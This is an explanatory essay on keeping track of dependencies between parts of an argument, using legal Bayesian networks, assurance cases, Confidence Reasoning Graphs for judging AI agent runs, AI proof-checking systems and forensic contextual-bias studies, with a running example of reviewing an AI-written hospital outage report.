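Modellers build larger networks from small patterns called *idioms*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several, and three of them preserve dependencies that a plain claim tree loses.

The *evidence accuracy* pattern gives an item of evidence two parents, the fact it should reveal and its own accuracy. For example, the result of an alcohol test depends on how much the driver drank and on whether medication affected the reading or the officer lied about it. Ancillary evidence can be connected to the accuracy node, and several items of evidence can share the same node. For the ten safety papers, a shared accuracy node would represent their common theory.

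In the hospital report, the clock had an 80% probability of being right, which gave A and B an 85% probability of both being true. The reviewer of C found a maintenance note about lost time synchronisation and put it aside. In an evidence network, the note would be linked to the clock. If such a note is ten times as likely when the clock is wrong as when it is right, the probability that the clock is right falls from 80% to 29%, and the probability that A and B are both true falls to 46%. The network's arrows record which sub-claims depend on the clock, so the reviewer doesn't have to work out which ones the note affects.

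The *evidence dependency* pattern covers two security cameras that point at the same spot. If a man who resembles the defendant walks past the first, he will probably walk past the second too. The network therefore has an arrow from the first camera's image to the second's, and a node for whether the cameras are dependent. A claim tree would show the images as two separate items supporting the defendant's presence.

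Suppose, with invented numbers, that each camera shows a matching person 90% of the time if the defendant was there and 10% of the time if he was not. One matching image then has a likelihood ratio of 9. A second matching image raises the joint ratio to 81 if it is independent of the first, but leaves it at 9 if it repeats the first. If there is a 70% chance that the second camera repeats the first, the joint ratio is only about 12. A reviewer who isn't sure whether two sources are dependent can therefore enter that uncertainty as a probability instead of treating the sources as either fully independent or fully dependent.

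The *scenario* pattern connects events that belong to one story. A scenario node has an arrow to each event, and each event has its own evidence. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a man planned a burglary, in which case he both borrowed a key and entered the house. If he planned nothing, each event still has a 20% probability, independently of the other. Each event then has an overall probability of 44%. If we learn that he borrowed the key, the probability that he entered the house rises to 75%, because the key makes the plan more likely. In a claim tree, evidence about the key would not change the probability of the other sub-claim. The rise is justified only if the plan explains both events, and a story assembled afterwards to fit the evidence can look just as coherent as one that does.

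### The Sally Clark case

Sally Clark's first son, Christopher, died in 1996 and her second, Harry, in January 1998. Both were only weeks old, and *Statistics and the law* (Dawid, 2008) describes the circumstances of their deaths as almost identical. A pathologist found bruises on Christopher's legs and damage inside his mouth, but concluded that he had died of a respiratory infection.

The 1 in 73 million figure that the jury heard at Clark's murder trial came from the paediatrician Roy Meadow. He got it by squaring the 1 in 8,543 chance that a baby in a family as well off as hers would die of sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS), as if the two deaths were independent.

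To see how much a cause shared by brothers, such as genes, can matter, suppose that each baby has a 1 in 100 risk in 1% of families, and that the risk in other families is low enough to keep the overall figure at 1 in 8,543. Among families with two babies, about one in a million would then lose both, which is 73 times as many as Meadow's calculation implies. His figure for a single death would still be correct, so checking it would not reveal the mistake.

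The figure of 1 in 73 million was also easy to misread as the probability that Clark was innocent. Two natural deaths in one family are rare, but so are two murders. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a rough comparison by supposing that mothers kill 1 baby in 10,000. Squaring that rate gives 1 in 100 million for two murders, which makes two natural deaths about 1.4 times as likely. This comparison also assumes independence, so it doesn't establish how probable Clark's guilt was. But it does show that nobody can judge her guilt from the 1 in 73 million figure without also estimating the probability of two murders.

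Norman Fenton and Martin Neil later built a Bayesian network of the case. Each son has a node for the cause of death, either SIDS or murder, with arrows to signs of bruising and signs of disease. Another arrow runs from the cause of the first death to the cause of the second. The two causes determine how many sons were murdered, which determines whether Clark is guilty.

| Evidence entered so far | Probability of guilt |
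|---|---|
| None beyond the two deaths | 0.079 |
| Bruising on the first son | 0.289 |
| No signs of disease in the first son | 0.309 |
| Bruising on the second son | 0.691 |
| No signs of disease in the second son | 0.702 |
| Changed after the appeal: signs of disease in the first son | 0.005 |

The trial evidence gives a 0.70 probability of guilt, which is too low for a criminal conviction. New evidence of disease emerged during the appeal. Adding it for the first son, as the Encyclopedia's account does, lowers the probability to 0.005. Signs of disease in the second son as well would lower it to 0.0009.

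The bruises on each son multiply the odds of Clark's guilt by about 5, while the absence of disease in the first son multiplies them by only 1.1. Changing that finding from "no signs" to "signs" divides the odds by about 500, which almost clears her. The arrow between the two causes of death also lets disease in the first son affect the verdict on the second death, because if the first boy died naturally, his mother is less likely to have killed his brother. Two reviewers who each examined only one death could not take this link into account.

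### Where the numbers come from

A network gives exact answers, but they are only as good as the numbers in its tables. *Sensitivity analysis* can show how much a doubtful number matters by varying it and recalculating. In the Clark case, the starting probability of guilt is an obvious number to vary. The following figures do this while keeping the strength of the evidence the same.

| Starting probability of guilt | After the trial evidence | With disease in the first son |
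|---|---|---|
| 2% | 36% | 0.1% |
| 7.9% | 70% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 87% | 1.3% |

People who disagree about the starting probability would disagree about the trial evidence, but all of them would acquit Clark after seeing the evidence of disease. When the answer is this stable, nobody needs to settle the exact starting probability. The Encyclopedia gives another example, a paternity case in which the genetic match was so strong that any starting probability above 0.008 leads to a final probability of at least 0.9.

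Larger networks are harder to test in this way. *Casing the Joint*, published by van Leeuwen and Hampson in August 2026, presents a network of 51 nodes and 67 arrows for a Dutch supermarket robbery. If every node has two possible values, there are about 2 quadrillion combinations, so the tables save an enormous amount of work. But the two modellers had to estimate most of the probabilities because few could come from data.

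Each estimate had seemed reasonable to them, but some of the results did not. One witness said the robber had a neck tattoo, which the defendant lacks, but her testimony had almost no effect in the network, and the evidence about his gun had none. The strongest evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 141, came from a witness who recognised the robber as her former partner only after she had heard who the defendant was. Her testimony raised the probability of guilt from 78% to 99.8%.

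The network handled dependent evidence correctly. A matching make of car raised the probability of guilt from 73% to 87%. Two more items about the car, with likelihood ratios of 12 and 14, then raised it only to 89%. Multiplying those ratios as if the items were independent would have given 99.9%.

Van Leeuwen and Hampson also calculated the probability of guilt for every possible combination of 16 items of evidence. With 13 items in the prosecution's favour, the probability could still be as low as 20%. But when all six items in either of two particular sets favoured the prosecution, it was at least 50%, whatever the other ten showed. A score that counts how many parts pass, such as FActScore's, would not account for which ones passed.

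When the network's results conflicted with their overall impression of the case, van Leeuwen and Hampson assumed the network was wrong. They acknowledge that their impression may have been the mistake, because people reason poorly about many probabilities at once. This is a serious difficulty for any network built from estimates, because adjusting the tables until the answer looks right would remove the main reason for calculating it.

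Defenders of networks reply that people who weigh evidence without one also make these estimates, but don't state them. Building a network at least requires people to write the estimates down and make them consistent with one another. This is a fair defence of using a network to find disagreements, but it doesn't show that a final figure of 99.8% is accurate.

### Disagreement about the diagram

Two careful people can also draw different networks of the same case. In the Erfurt experiment, the choice of whether to count a missing witness changed the calculated probability of guilt by about 20 percentage points.

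Standard patterns reduce this freedom. Fenton, Neil and colleagues (2018) used them to model the Simonshaven case, a Dutch murder, in one of a series of analyses that each took a different approach. Another response is to accept several diagrams. *Modelling Competing Legal Arguments using Bayesian Model Comparison and Averaging* (Neil, Fenton and colleagues, 2019) compares and averages models that people built independently, without requiring them to agree on variables or causes. This allows for known disagreements, but if every modeller overlooks the clock, the averaged model will omit it too.

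A better diagram resolves some apparent failures of probability theory. The 2019 blog post *Challenging claims that probability theory is incompatible with legal reasoning* gives the example of Fred, who has an identical twin. A witness saw someone who looked exactly like Fred running from a crime. Her testimony is equally likely whether the man was Fred or his twin, so its likelihood ratio between the two is 1. Critics conclude that obviously relevant evidence is worthless under probability theory.

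The post replies that the culprit could be neither brother. Suppose Fred and his twin each start with a 10% probability of being the culprit, and a culprit from outside the family would look like them 1% of the time. The testimony then raises Fred's probability from 10% to 48%, although it doesn't distinguish him from his twin. The paradox arose because the critics reduced several possibilities to two. A reviewer can make the same mistake by comparing an AI's explanation with a single rival.

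### Joining what happened with who did it

Di Bello raises a problem that better numbers would not solve. In a Connecticut case, the prosecution alleged that Evans shot Reginald May outside May's home in 2017. A surveillance video showed a man leaving a dark SUV, walking towards the building and returning about four minutes later. Two people who knew May identified the man in a still image as Evans, and the SUV was consistent with his. Police later found the gun in a nature reserve, and Evans's phone had connected to a mast near the reserve the day after the shooting.

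A simple network treats these as five independent signs of guilt, although they depend on each other. With Di Bello's illustrative ratios of 3, 5, 4, 2 and 2, the joint ratio is 240, which raises a 1% probability of guilt to about 71%. But the video, for example, only suggests that whoever appears in it was the shooter. The identification establishes who that person is, and would mean nothing without the video. In the same way, the phone matters only because someone left the gun nearby, and the gun points to Evans only because of the phone.

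Di Bello therefore separates *event* claims, about what happened, from *identity* claims, about who did it. If the man in the video was near the scene and that man was Evans, then Evans was near the scene. An ordinary network can include this inference by making the first two claims parents of "Evans was near the scene" and setting its probability to 1 when both are true. If either is false, Evans could still have been there unseen, so a background probability is used for those cases.

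This produces usable numbers, but it encodes only one case of the general rule that if Evans is the man in the video, whatever is true of that man is true of Evans. The modeller has to notice each place where the rule applies and write a new table for it. There is also no obvious place for evidence about a connection, such as a ballistics test that matches the gun to the bullets and so supports the statement that whoever left the gun there was probably the shooter.

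Di Bello attributes the problem to standard networks, not to probability itself. A richer formal language that can refer to people, places and identity might solve it. Such languages exist, but they were not designed for legal evidence, and Di Bello leaves open how well they would work there.

AI reports contain the same kind of inference. Sub-claim B in the hospital report is that the update changed the files at 02:10. The log supports only the claim that something changed them then, so identifying that something as the update is a further inference. The misreported results in *Beyond fabrication* were similar, since real numbers were attributed to the wrong experiment. A network can represent such a link only if someone thinks to make it a separate node.

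### When evidence passes from person to person

Pilditch and colleagues argue that Bayesian networks cannot, even in principle, be scaled up to many ordinary situations in which people talk to one another. In their storm example, though, a network can calculate exactly how much a shared report weakens the evidence. The weather reports that Alex and Jessie read are right 80% of the time, and each friend passes on the prediction correctly 80% of the time. If the probability of a storm starts at 50%, Alex's prediction raises it to 68%. Jessie's then raises it to 82% if she read a different report, but only to 76% if they read the same one.

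Now suppose we hear only from Danny, who has spoken to both friends. The network needs a table of how likely he is to predict a storm, given what they predict. Pilditch and colleagues set this at 70% if both friends predict a storm, 50% if they disagree and 30% if neither does. Danny's prediction then raises the probability of a storm to 57%, whether or not his friends read the same report. Pilditch and colleagues therefore conclude that the modeller has to supply the discount for a shared report.

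The example overstates the problem, because its identical results come from the even spacing of 70, 50 and 30. If Danny predicts a storm only when both friends do, his prediction makes a storm 82% likely when the friends rely on separate reports and 76% likely when they share one, although his table is the same in both cases. A network can therefore represent dependence that passes through an intermediary if we know how he combines what he hears.

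The rest of their argument is stronger. Danny's table describes what he does, not what he should do. He may already have allowed for the shared report, and unless we know whether he did, we can't tell how much to discount his prediction. In a larger group, we usually don't know who has spoken to whom. People also answer each other, which creates loops that a standard network can't contain, and exact calculation quickly becomes impractical as the number of people grows.

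Pilditch and colleagues suggest passing on details along with conclusions. If three neighbours each say that "someone saw a bear", a listener may count three sightings, but if each says that John saw a bear on Tuesday at ten in the evening, she knows they are reporting the same sighting. A reviewer who approves a sub-claim can do the same by naming the log, test or person that the verdict is based on.

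### Scenarios and arguments

Some methods keep the links between parts without calculating probabilities. In the scenario approach, investigators write at least two complete accounts of what happened, including one in which the suspect is innocent, and compare how well each explains the evidence. Van Leeuwen and Hampson value this as protection against tunnel vision, because each item has to fit an innocent account as well as a guilty one. But the approach has no rule for weighing items that conflict or depend on one another. Probability theory provides such a rule but doesn't determine which possibilities a modeller should include, so the two work better together, and Van Leeuwen and Hampson combine them in their robbery network.

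Argument-based methods are closer to Wigmore's charts. They treat a trial as a contest of arguments and counterarguments, which the side with the better arguments overall should win. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even an estimated probability can be objected to in such a system. This suits a reviewer who has good reason to doubt a step but no basis for putting a number on the doubt. *Assurance cases*, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use, also set out reasons and evidence this way. But a diagram of objections can't show how much an objection weakens a conclusion. A reviewer could record that the hospital's clock may have been wrong, but she would still need probabilities to find that the maintenance note leaves A and B more likely than not to contain an error.

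## Which ways of reviewing AI work keep the links between parts?

Several methods of reviewing complex claims keep some of the links between parts, but none keeps them all. Assurance cases are best at showing whether the parts are enough to establish the whole. Systems that check AI-written proofs track which parts rely on which others. To show how uncertain linked parts are when taken together, reviewers need a probability model, but the newest one for AI agents multiplies the parts' probabilities as if the parts were independent.

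### How an assurance case justifies each step

Since the 1970s, safety engineers have written structured arguments to explain how a system's design and tests combine to make it safe. In a modern assurance case, evidence supports the lowest claims, and each higher claim comes with a stated reason why the claims below it are enough to support it.

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) gives the example of a claim that a company tested its software properly. The sub-claims are that the engineers judged the test results correctly, that the test procedure was sound, and that they tested the software actually in use. All three could be true and the testing could still be flawed in another way. The engineers therefore add a *side claim* that the testing could be flawed only in these three ways, which they must support with evidence, such as a systematic search for hazards.

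Ought's judges also considered whether the sub-claims were enough, but they had only the sub-claims to judge from and often overlooked gaps. A side claim, by contrast, needs its own evidence, which other people can challenge. In many existing assurance cases, the sub-claims strongly support the claim above without guaranteeing it. Bloomfield and Rushby want every step to be deductive, meaning that the claim must be true if the sub-claims and the side claim are. If engineers can't yet justify a step, the software should insert a side claim reading "something missing here", which stays in the diagram without support until someone replaces it. This makes the gap visible, but somebody still has to think of the fourth threat.

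One side claim can support steps in several parts of an argument, and Bloomfield and Rushby note that the argument is then no longer a tree. In the invented hospital report, the side claim that the server's clock was right could support both A (the outage began after the update) and B (the update changed the component that failed).

### Looking for doubts that would undo the argument

Bloomfield and Rushby call such doubts *defeaters*. A *rebutting* defeater is evidence that a claim is false. An *undercutting* defeater is a reason why the evidence doesn't justify the claim, even if the claim is true. For example, engineers may have thoroughly checked their method for judging test results, but only on the previous version of the system. If the requirements have changed since, the check provides no evidence that the method works for the new ones. Estimating a likelihood ratio, even roughly,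 can reveal such problems.

An Assurance 2.0 case is complete only when people have searched thoroughly for defeaters (objections to the argument) and have either answered each one or knowingly accepted the remaining doubt. The objections and answers stay in the case. A second team can also write a *countercase*, which argues that the main claim is false and needs only one strong defeater to succeed. If that team works in complete isolation, it may raise irrelevant objections, because its argument may have a completely different structure. In 2020, Bloomfield and Rushby had not yet evaluated how useful countercases are.

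Building a countercase means assigning someone to look for rival explanations, which an AI's report on an outage may not mention. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) recommend in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* that people outside an AI company do this for the company's safety arguments, because developers have blind spots about their own systems.

### What happens when engineers add numbers

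Barrett and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0 to part of an argument that an AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. To be 95% confident in that part, they needed 99.3% confidence in each of its seven components, whether they multiplied the components' probabilities or added up the doubts. They expect such confidence to be very hard to reach, especially for judgements about the future, and a full safety case has many more components. Several different arguments for the same claim might lower the requirement, but only if they don't share an assumption the way the ten safety papers did.

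Rating claims in words instead of numbers doesn't avoid the problem. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that 15 to 25 claims rated "high" might together deserve only "medium".

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined 12 proposed methods for calculating confidence in such arguments. Five used Bayesian networks, five used belief functions like Clermont's or something similar, and two used neither. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, small changes to the inventors' own examples made all 12 give implausible results. Graydon and Holloway also found little evidence that any of the methods would give trustworthy results in practice. The inventors usually present one example with a plausible answer instead of a controlled experiment or a study of past cases.

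Bloomfield and Rushby respond by judging an argument's logic separately from its probability, and by using Bayesian networks only for single steps. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2026) presents a newer method that chooses its calculation according to how independent the sub-claims are. When the dependence is unknown, it can use the same upper and lower limits as the earlier table for 20 and 100 steps. They show that Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples don't affect the method, but a method that passes that test can still mislead the engineers who use it.

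A calculation can show which assumptions matter even if nobody trusts the final figure. For example, *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) rates one assumption as fully believed, partly believed and fully disbelieved, and recalculates the probability of the top claim each time. As belief in the assumption fell, the top claim became less probable and the estimate became less certain.

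### Confidence Reasoning Graphs

King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Reasoning Graphs*, adapt assurance cases to a common problem, which is to decide whether an AI agent has completed its task when all we have is the record of what it did. Their method has four steps:

1. A model splits the claim "the agent succeeded" into parts that are each necessary and together sufficient. For a bug fix, the parts might be that the agent removed the bug and that it introduced no new ones. The model splits these further until it can check each part directly.
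2. The model attaches evidence from the record to each of the lowest parts and labels it as supporting the part, undermining it or leaving it unverified. One item of evidence can be attached to several parts.
3. In a separate request for each part, a model estimates the probability that the part is true.
4. The program multiplies the probabilities.

The multiplication assumes the parts are independent given the agent's record. King and colleagues tested the method on 2,094 records from three agent models. The table compares it with directly asking the same model, Qwen-3.8 27B, how likely it was that the agent succeeded. The *gap* is the average difference between stated confidence and actual success rate among runs with similar confidence. *Ranking* is the chance that a successful run received higher confidence than a failed one, where guessing gives 50%.

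| | Software repair | Office workflows | Long tasks with supplied skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 73% | 39% | 49% |
| Gap, asked directly | 18 points | 49 points | 41 points |
| Gap, reasoning graph | 9 points | 13 points | 11 points |
| Ranking, asked directly | 66% | 60% | 65% |
| Ranking, reasoning graph | 57% | 62% | 65% |

The graphs made the model's confidence much more realistic, but hardly more useful for separating good runs from bad ones. For software repair, they made it less useful for this. Much of the improvement came from correcting overconfidence. When King and colleagues used labelled examples to rescale both sets of answers, the gap for office workflows shrank to 16 points for direct answers and 7 for the graphs.

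Drawing the graph made little difference by itself. On a separate set of tasks, the gap was 38 points when the model was told to reason in this style, 35 when it read a finished graph and gave an overall figure, and 10 when the program multiplied the separate estimates. Similarly, judging each item barely changed the students' overall estimates in the Erfurt experiment. Multiplication also did better than most other rules on the same graphs. For office workflows, the gap was 51 points with averaging, 28 with the lowest probability of any part, and 13 with multiplication.

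The parts often failed to meet the method's own conditions. For software repair, three AI judges found that the parts covered the claim above them in only 67% to 82% of checks on Qwen's graphs, compared with 92% to 99% for graphs by GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger model. But GPT-5.6 Sol's final estimates were less realistic. For office workflows, its average confidence was 15%, although 39% of the runs succeeded. All three judges found more overlap between parts in its graphs, and multiplying the confidence in overlapping parts counts the same doubt twice. That may partly explain why its estimates were less realistic, but GPT-5.6 Sol also made the separate estimates, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of overlap. Either way, a realistic final estimate is poor evidence that the graph behind it is sound.

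One failure resembles the overlooked note about the hospital's clock. An agent entered a status that wasn't allowed, corrected it after the system rejected it, and completed the task. The graph included the rejection but not the correction, so the part about following the rules received an estimate of 10% and the whole run 8%. A person can trace the low estimate to that step, find the correction in the record of the run, and overrule the estimate.

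King and colleagues point out that a program could instead estimate the probability of each part assuming the earlier ones are true, which would make multiplying the probabilities exact. They didn't try this because it needs more complicated questions and because errors in the answers could make the result depend on the order of the parts.

### Keeping track of dependencies in AI-written proofs

*Stellar Colosseum* (Lin, Woodruff and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Google Research in which many AI agents write a long proof together. The system divides the planned proof into sections and records which other sections each one may use. A reviewer then checks each section together with the finished sections it relies on, so the reviewer can notice if the section misuses an earlier result.

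A second check covers the whole proof, because sections that look right on their own can still form a faulty proof. One section may use another's result under the wrong assumptions, a definition may change partway through, the proof may omit a case, or the conclusion may differ from what the agents set out to prove. If the problem lies between two sections, the reviewer names both. One fatal error is enough to reject the proof, no matter how many other reviewers approved it.

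According to an automated grader, Gemini 3.1 Pro produced correct proofs for 30% of 300 research-level problems by itself and 54% with this system. This comparison doesn't show how much the dependency checks contributed, because the system also explores many strategies and makes many attempts.

*Eureka* (Wong, Cui and colleagues, 2026) sets out rules for when a system may accept a claim whose parts have all passed. Passing the parts is never enough, because a separate *merge check* must also confirm that they are consistent, fit together and share compatible assumptions. Wong and colleagues prove that the root claim is correct if all the checks on the lowest parts and all the merge checks are reliable and pass. The theorem doesn't show how to build a reliable merge check, which is the hard part for a claim about the world.

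*Eureka* also covers claims that support one another in a circle. The hospital report might argue that the clock was right because the log shows the update at its scheduled time, and that the update ran on schedule because the log shows it at that time. A reviewer who checks each claim while assuming the other is true would accept both. Under Wong and colleagues' rule, the system must treat the circle as one unit and accept it only after a joint check, such as a comparison with another server's clock. In tests, the system completed all 170 tasks and issued 3,948 acceptance certificates, and Wong and colleagues observed no acceptance without one. This is good evidence that the software enforces its rules, but weaker evidence that the checks are right.

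Two other systems keep more detailed records. *EULER* (2026), a system for mathematical research, keeps one record of whether each part has passed and another of whether the parts together cover the claim. It also checks for parts that are true of different objects. For example, if one server has enough memory for a program and another has enough disk space, it doesn't follow that any server has both. *Beyond Natural Language* (2026) describes a checker that lists the dependencies each supported claim uses. It lists only dependencies stated in accepted support for the claim, so it leaves out unstated assumptions.

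### What each structure records

| Structure | Which part uses which | Whether the parts suffice | Shared assumptions | Joint uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain claim tree | Only a claim and its own sub-claims | Sometimes, as a separate judgement | No | No |
| Assurance 2.0 | Yes, including links between branches | Yes, as a side claim with evidence | Yes, if someone states them | Partly, by a separate calculation |
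| Bayesian network | Yes | Only through its probability tables | Yes, if someone includes them | Yes |
| Confidence Reasoning Graph | Only a claim and its own sub-claims | Intended, but not checked before use | Only as evidence attached to several parts | No, it assumes independence |
| Stellar Colosseum | Yes | Yes, by checking the whole proof | Yes, if a section or reviewer identifies them | No, it accepts or rejects |
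| Eureka | Yes | Yes, by a merge check | Yes, if the merge check covers them | No, it accepts or leaves unresolved |

Prover-estimator debate also allows for joint uncertainty. In every row of the table, a shared assumption appears only if a person or model has noticed it. An assurance case and a Bayesian network work well together, because the assurance case requires evidence that the parts are enough to support the overall claim, and the network can calculate how a shared assumption affects those parts.

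### Reviewing the hospital report again

These structures suggest four additions to the review of the hospital report.

**Reviewers can check the link as well as the parts.** The report's conclusion that the update caused the outage rests on A, B and C (no other change explains the outage). The missing side claim is that only a change could have caused it. If the AI system has to support that claim with evidence, such as a hardware test, somebody will probably look at the disk. No experiment has tested whether requiring such evidence leads reviewers to better verdicts. The idea that it would is an inference from the gaps that Ought's judges missed.

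To **list shared sources**, each reviewer writes down what the evidence for a sub-claim relies on. The lists for A and B would both include the server log and its clock, so anyone who finds the maintenance note about lost time synchronisation would know which sub-claims it affects. For AI research, the list should also include common methods, training data and model weights, which Bowkis and colleagues identify as causes of linked errors. The benefit of these lists is also an inference. A list alone may change little, because people in Strittmatter and colleagues' experiment noticed dependence without allowing for it.

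**One reviewer can judge linked parts together.** That reviewer should receive A, B and all the evidence about the clock, much as a reviewer in Stellar Colosseum receives a section along with the sections it relies on. Lin and colleagues show that a system with this feature can work well, but they don't test the feature separately.

**Reviewers can check how much the conclusion depends on the shared assumption.** In the invented figures, A and B are certainly both true if the clock is right and have a 25% chance of both being true if it is wrong. Suppose there is also a 90% chance, whether or not the clock is right, that C is true and the step to the root claim holds. The whole argument then has a 90% chance of holding if the clock is right and a 23% chance if it is wrong. If the hospital requires a 75% chance that the argument holds before it removes the update, the clock has to be at least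 78% likely to be right. The reviewers therefore only need to agree on whether that likelihood is above or below 78%.

The result follows with certainty from the numbers. The 2026 study of assurance arguments only demonstrated the calculation, so it is an inference that reviewers make better decisions after such a test. Of the procedures in this section, multiplying separate estimates has the most direct experimental support, but King and colleagues tested it with AI models instead of human reviewers.

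In this example, connecting the maintenance note to the clock matters far more than calculating the dependence exactly. The note lowers the chance that the clock is right from 80% to 29%.

| Chance that the whole argument holds | Multiplying as if A and B were independent | Allowing for the shared clock |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody connects the note to the clock | 73% | 77% |
| Reviewers connect the note to the clock | 37% | 42% |

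Assuming independence changes the answer by 4 or 5 points, while overlooking the note changes it by about 35. The independence assumption does little harm here because the argument needs both A and B, so the shared clock only makes the product slightly too low. The assumption did far more harm with the ten safety papers, because each was a separate reason to believe the same conclusion. A reviewer who multiplies should first check whether the argument needs all the parts or whether each part separately supports the same claim.

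## How much of the case should the checker of one part see?

The checker of one part should see whatever affects how to interpret the evidence for that part, but usually not other evidence for the final conclusion. Forensic scientists have argued about this for two decades. Suppose an examiner comparing a smudged fingerprint from a crime scene with a suspect's print learns that the suspect has confessed. She may interpret the unclear lines to fit the confession and report a match. The court then treats the confession and the match as separate pieces of evidence, although the match partly depends on the confession. An examiner who knows nothing about the case can't make this mistake, but she may misread the print if nobody tells her it came from a curved surface. Ought's judges similarly misread quotations because they couldn't see the rest of the review.

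### Experiments on forensic examiners

*Contextual bias* occurs when irrelevant information changes an examiner's judgement of a comparison. In 2004 the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to an American, Brandon Mayfield. Several FBI examiners and an examiner working for Mayfield's defence reached the same conclusion before the Spanish authorities matched the print to someone else (Kassin, Dror and Kukucka, 2013, *The forensic confirmation bias*).

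In *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) used this error to test five fingerprint experts who had each declared a match in a real case about five years earlier. A colleague showed each expert the pair of prints from that case, but said it was the pair from the Madrid error and asked the expert to ignore that and judge only the prints. The experts had agreed to be tested at some point that year but didn't know this was the test. One still saw a match, three now saw a definite non-match, and one could not decide.

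Other experiments had more mixed results.

| Examiners | Extra information | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 6 fingerprint experts, 8 pairs of prints | The suspect confessed, or was in custody at the time | Custody story changed 17% of earlier correct matches |
| 10 polygraph examiners, 14 unclear charts | The person tested, or someone else, later confessed | Readings moved towards the story |
| 12 Dutch shoe-print examiners, 8 pairs | A case description suggesting a match | No effect |
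| 6 Dutch firearms examiners, 6 pairs of bullets seen twice | A case description suggesting a match | 10 of 36 judgements changed, but the description had no significant effect |

*Assessing cognitive bias in forensic decisions*, by Curley, Munro and colleagues, criticises this research for small samples and weak designs. The Madrid experiment had only five participants and no control group. But another study found that examiners who see the same prints twice change their conclusion about 10% of the time. If that rate applied to the five experts, the chance of at least four changing their minds would be about 1 in 2,200, so ordinary inconsistency is a poor explanation for the Madrid result. The 17% in the first row of the table is much closer to the 10% rate.

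Even DNA analysis can require subjective judgement. In a gang-rape case, analysts who knew that the prosecution needed support for an accomplice's testimony concluded that a mixed DNA sample implicated one of the men he had named. Researchers later gave the sample to 17 analysts without telling them about the case. One agreed with the original conclusion, four could not decide and 12 excluded the man. But in a separate study, 108 laboratories also gave widely varying answers when interpreting mixed samples, so the difficulty of the sample may explain part of the disagreement with the original analysts.

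A 2019 review by researchers from the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, covered 29 studies in 14 forensic disciplines. In *The effects of cognitive bias, examiner expertise, and stimulus material* (2024), Pena, Stoiloff and colleagues found that withholding case information from fingerprint experts and students made no difference. The Dutch examiners may have resisted bias because they followed strict procedures, such as scoring each feature of a shoe print and adding up the scores, or the stories may have been too weak to influence them. The polygraph effect disappeared when the charts were clear. Context can therefore change how examiners read unclear evidence, but these experiments don't establish how often this happens in ordinary casework.

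A confession can also change evidence before an examiner sees it. In one experiment, eyewitnesses to a staged theft picked someone from a line-up. When researchers told them that another person in the line-up had confessed, 61% changed their identification. *Camera footage and identification testimony undermine the availability of exculpatory alibi evidence* reports that alibi witnesses have also stopped supporting innocent suspects after hearing of a confession.

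### A more accurate examiner can be less useful

Curley and colleagues argue that irrelevant context doesn't always cause errors and may sometimes make examiners more accurate. Even if context does make examiners more accurate, the court may still reach worse verdicts. Thompson (2023), in *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility*, calls this the *criminalist's paradox*.

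In an invented example, half of all suspects are guilty, and the print at the scene is the suspect's if he is guilty and someone else's if he is innocent. Guilty suspects confess 90% of the time and innocent ones 10% of the time. An examiner who sees only the smudged print is right 80% of the time about whether it is the suspect's. If she also knows whether he confessed, she will be right most often by calling the print his when he confessed and someone else's when he didn't, even if the print itself looks otherwise.

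| | Examiner sees only the print | Examiner also knows about the confession |
|---|---|---|
| Her report is right | 80% | 90% |
| Probability of guilt after a confession and a reported match | 97% | 90% |
| What a court calculates if it assumes independence | 97% | 99% |

The informed examiner is more accurate, but her report only repeats the confession. A court that doesn't know this multiplies the confession's likelihood ratio of 9 by another 9 for her report and puts the probability of guilt at 99% instead of the correct 90%. The court also loses print evidence that could have cast doubt on the confession. If an examiner who saw only the print had reported no match, the probability of guilt would have dropped from 90% to 69%.

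Real examiners probably give context less weight than this, but even a slight influence can matter. Thompson models an examiner who reports a match whenever two prints look similar enough. Using data from a large study of fingerprint examiners, he estimates that a reported match has a likelihood ratio of about 500. If a confession leads the examiner to accept slightly less similarity, the ratio can fall to about 250, and a larger shift reduces it to about 39. The ratio falls because false matches are very rare at first, so lowering the standard increases them by a much larger factor than it increases true matches.

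Thompson then simulates a legal system with one eyewitness and one examiner per case. Lowering the examiner's standard raised the conviction rate from 62% to 74% for guilty suspects and from 1.6% to 6.3% for innocent ones. When 90% of suspects were guilty, low standards gave the best overall results, even though the simulation treated a false conviction as ten times as bad as a false acquittal. Context could therefore help if examiners adjusted their standards correctly. But Thompson points out that examiners hear about the rest of the case mainly from police and prosecutors, whose account may be incomplete or one-sided. The reviewer of one sub-claim has a similar problem if she learns about the rest of the case from the AI system whose claim she is checking.

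Many philosophers hold that people should use all the relevant information they have. Sikorski and Gebharter (2025), in *The Criminalist's Paradox as a Counterexample to the Principle of Total Evidence*, argue that the examiner is an exception because someone else will combine her conclusion with the same information.

### Controlling what examiners see, and when

The National Commission on Forensic Science, a US advisory body, recommended that examiners use only *task-relevant* information. Thompson gives a formal test. If E is the evidence, H is the claim that two prints come from the same person, and I is some extra information, then I is task-relevant if

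P(E given H and I) ≠ P(E given H),

or if the same inequality holds when H is false. A curved surface passes the test because it changes how a print looks. So does the fact that police collected a suspect's shoe six months after the crime, since the sole would have worn down. A confession fails the test, because if the print is the suspect's, it should look the same whether or not he confessed.

Not everyone accepts this definition. Curley and colleagues note in their *Reply* to a critical letter that the subcommittee that proposed it was not unanimous. ENFSI, a network of European forensic institutes, warns that results reported without the context of the case may mislead, though it now specifies that this context should be task-relevant.

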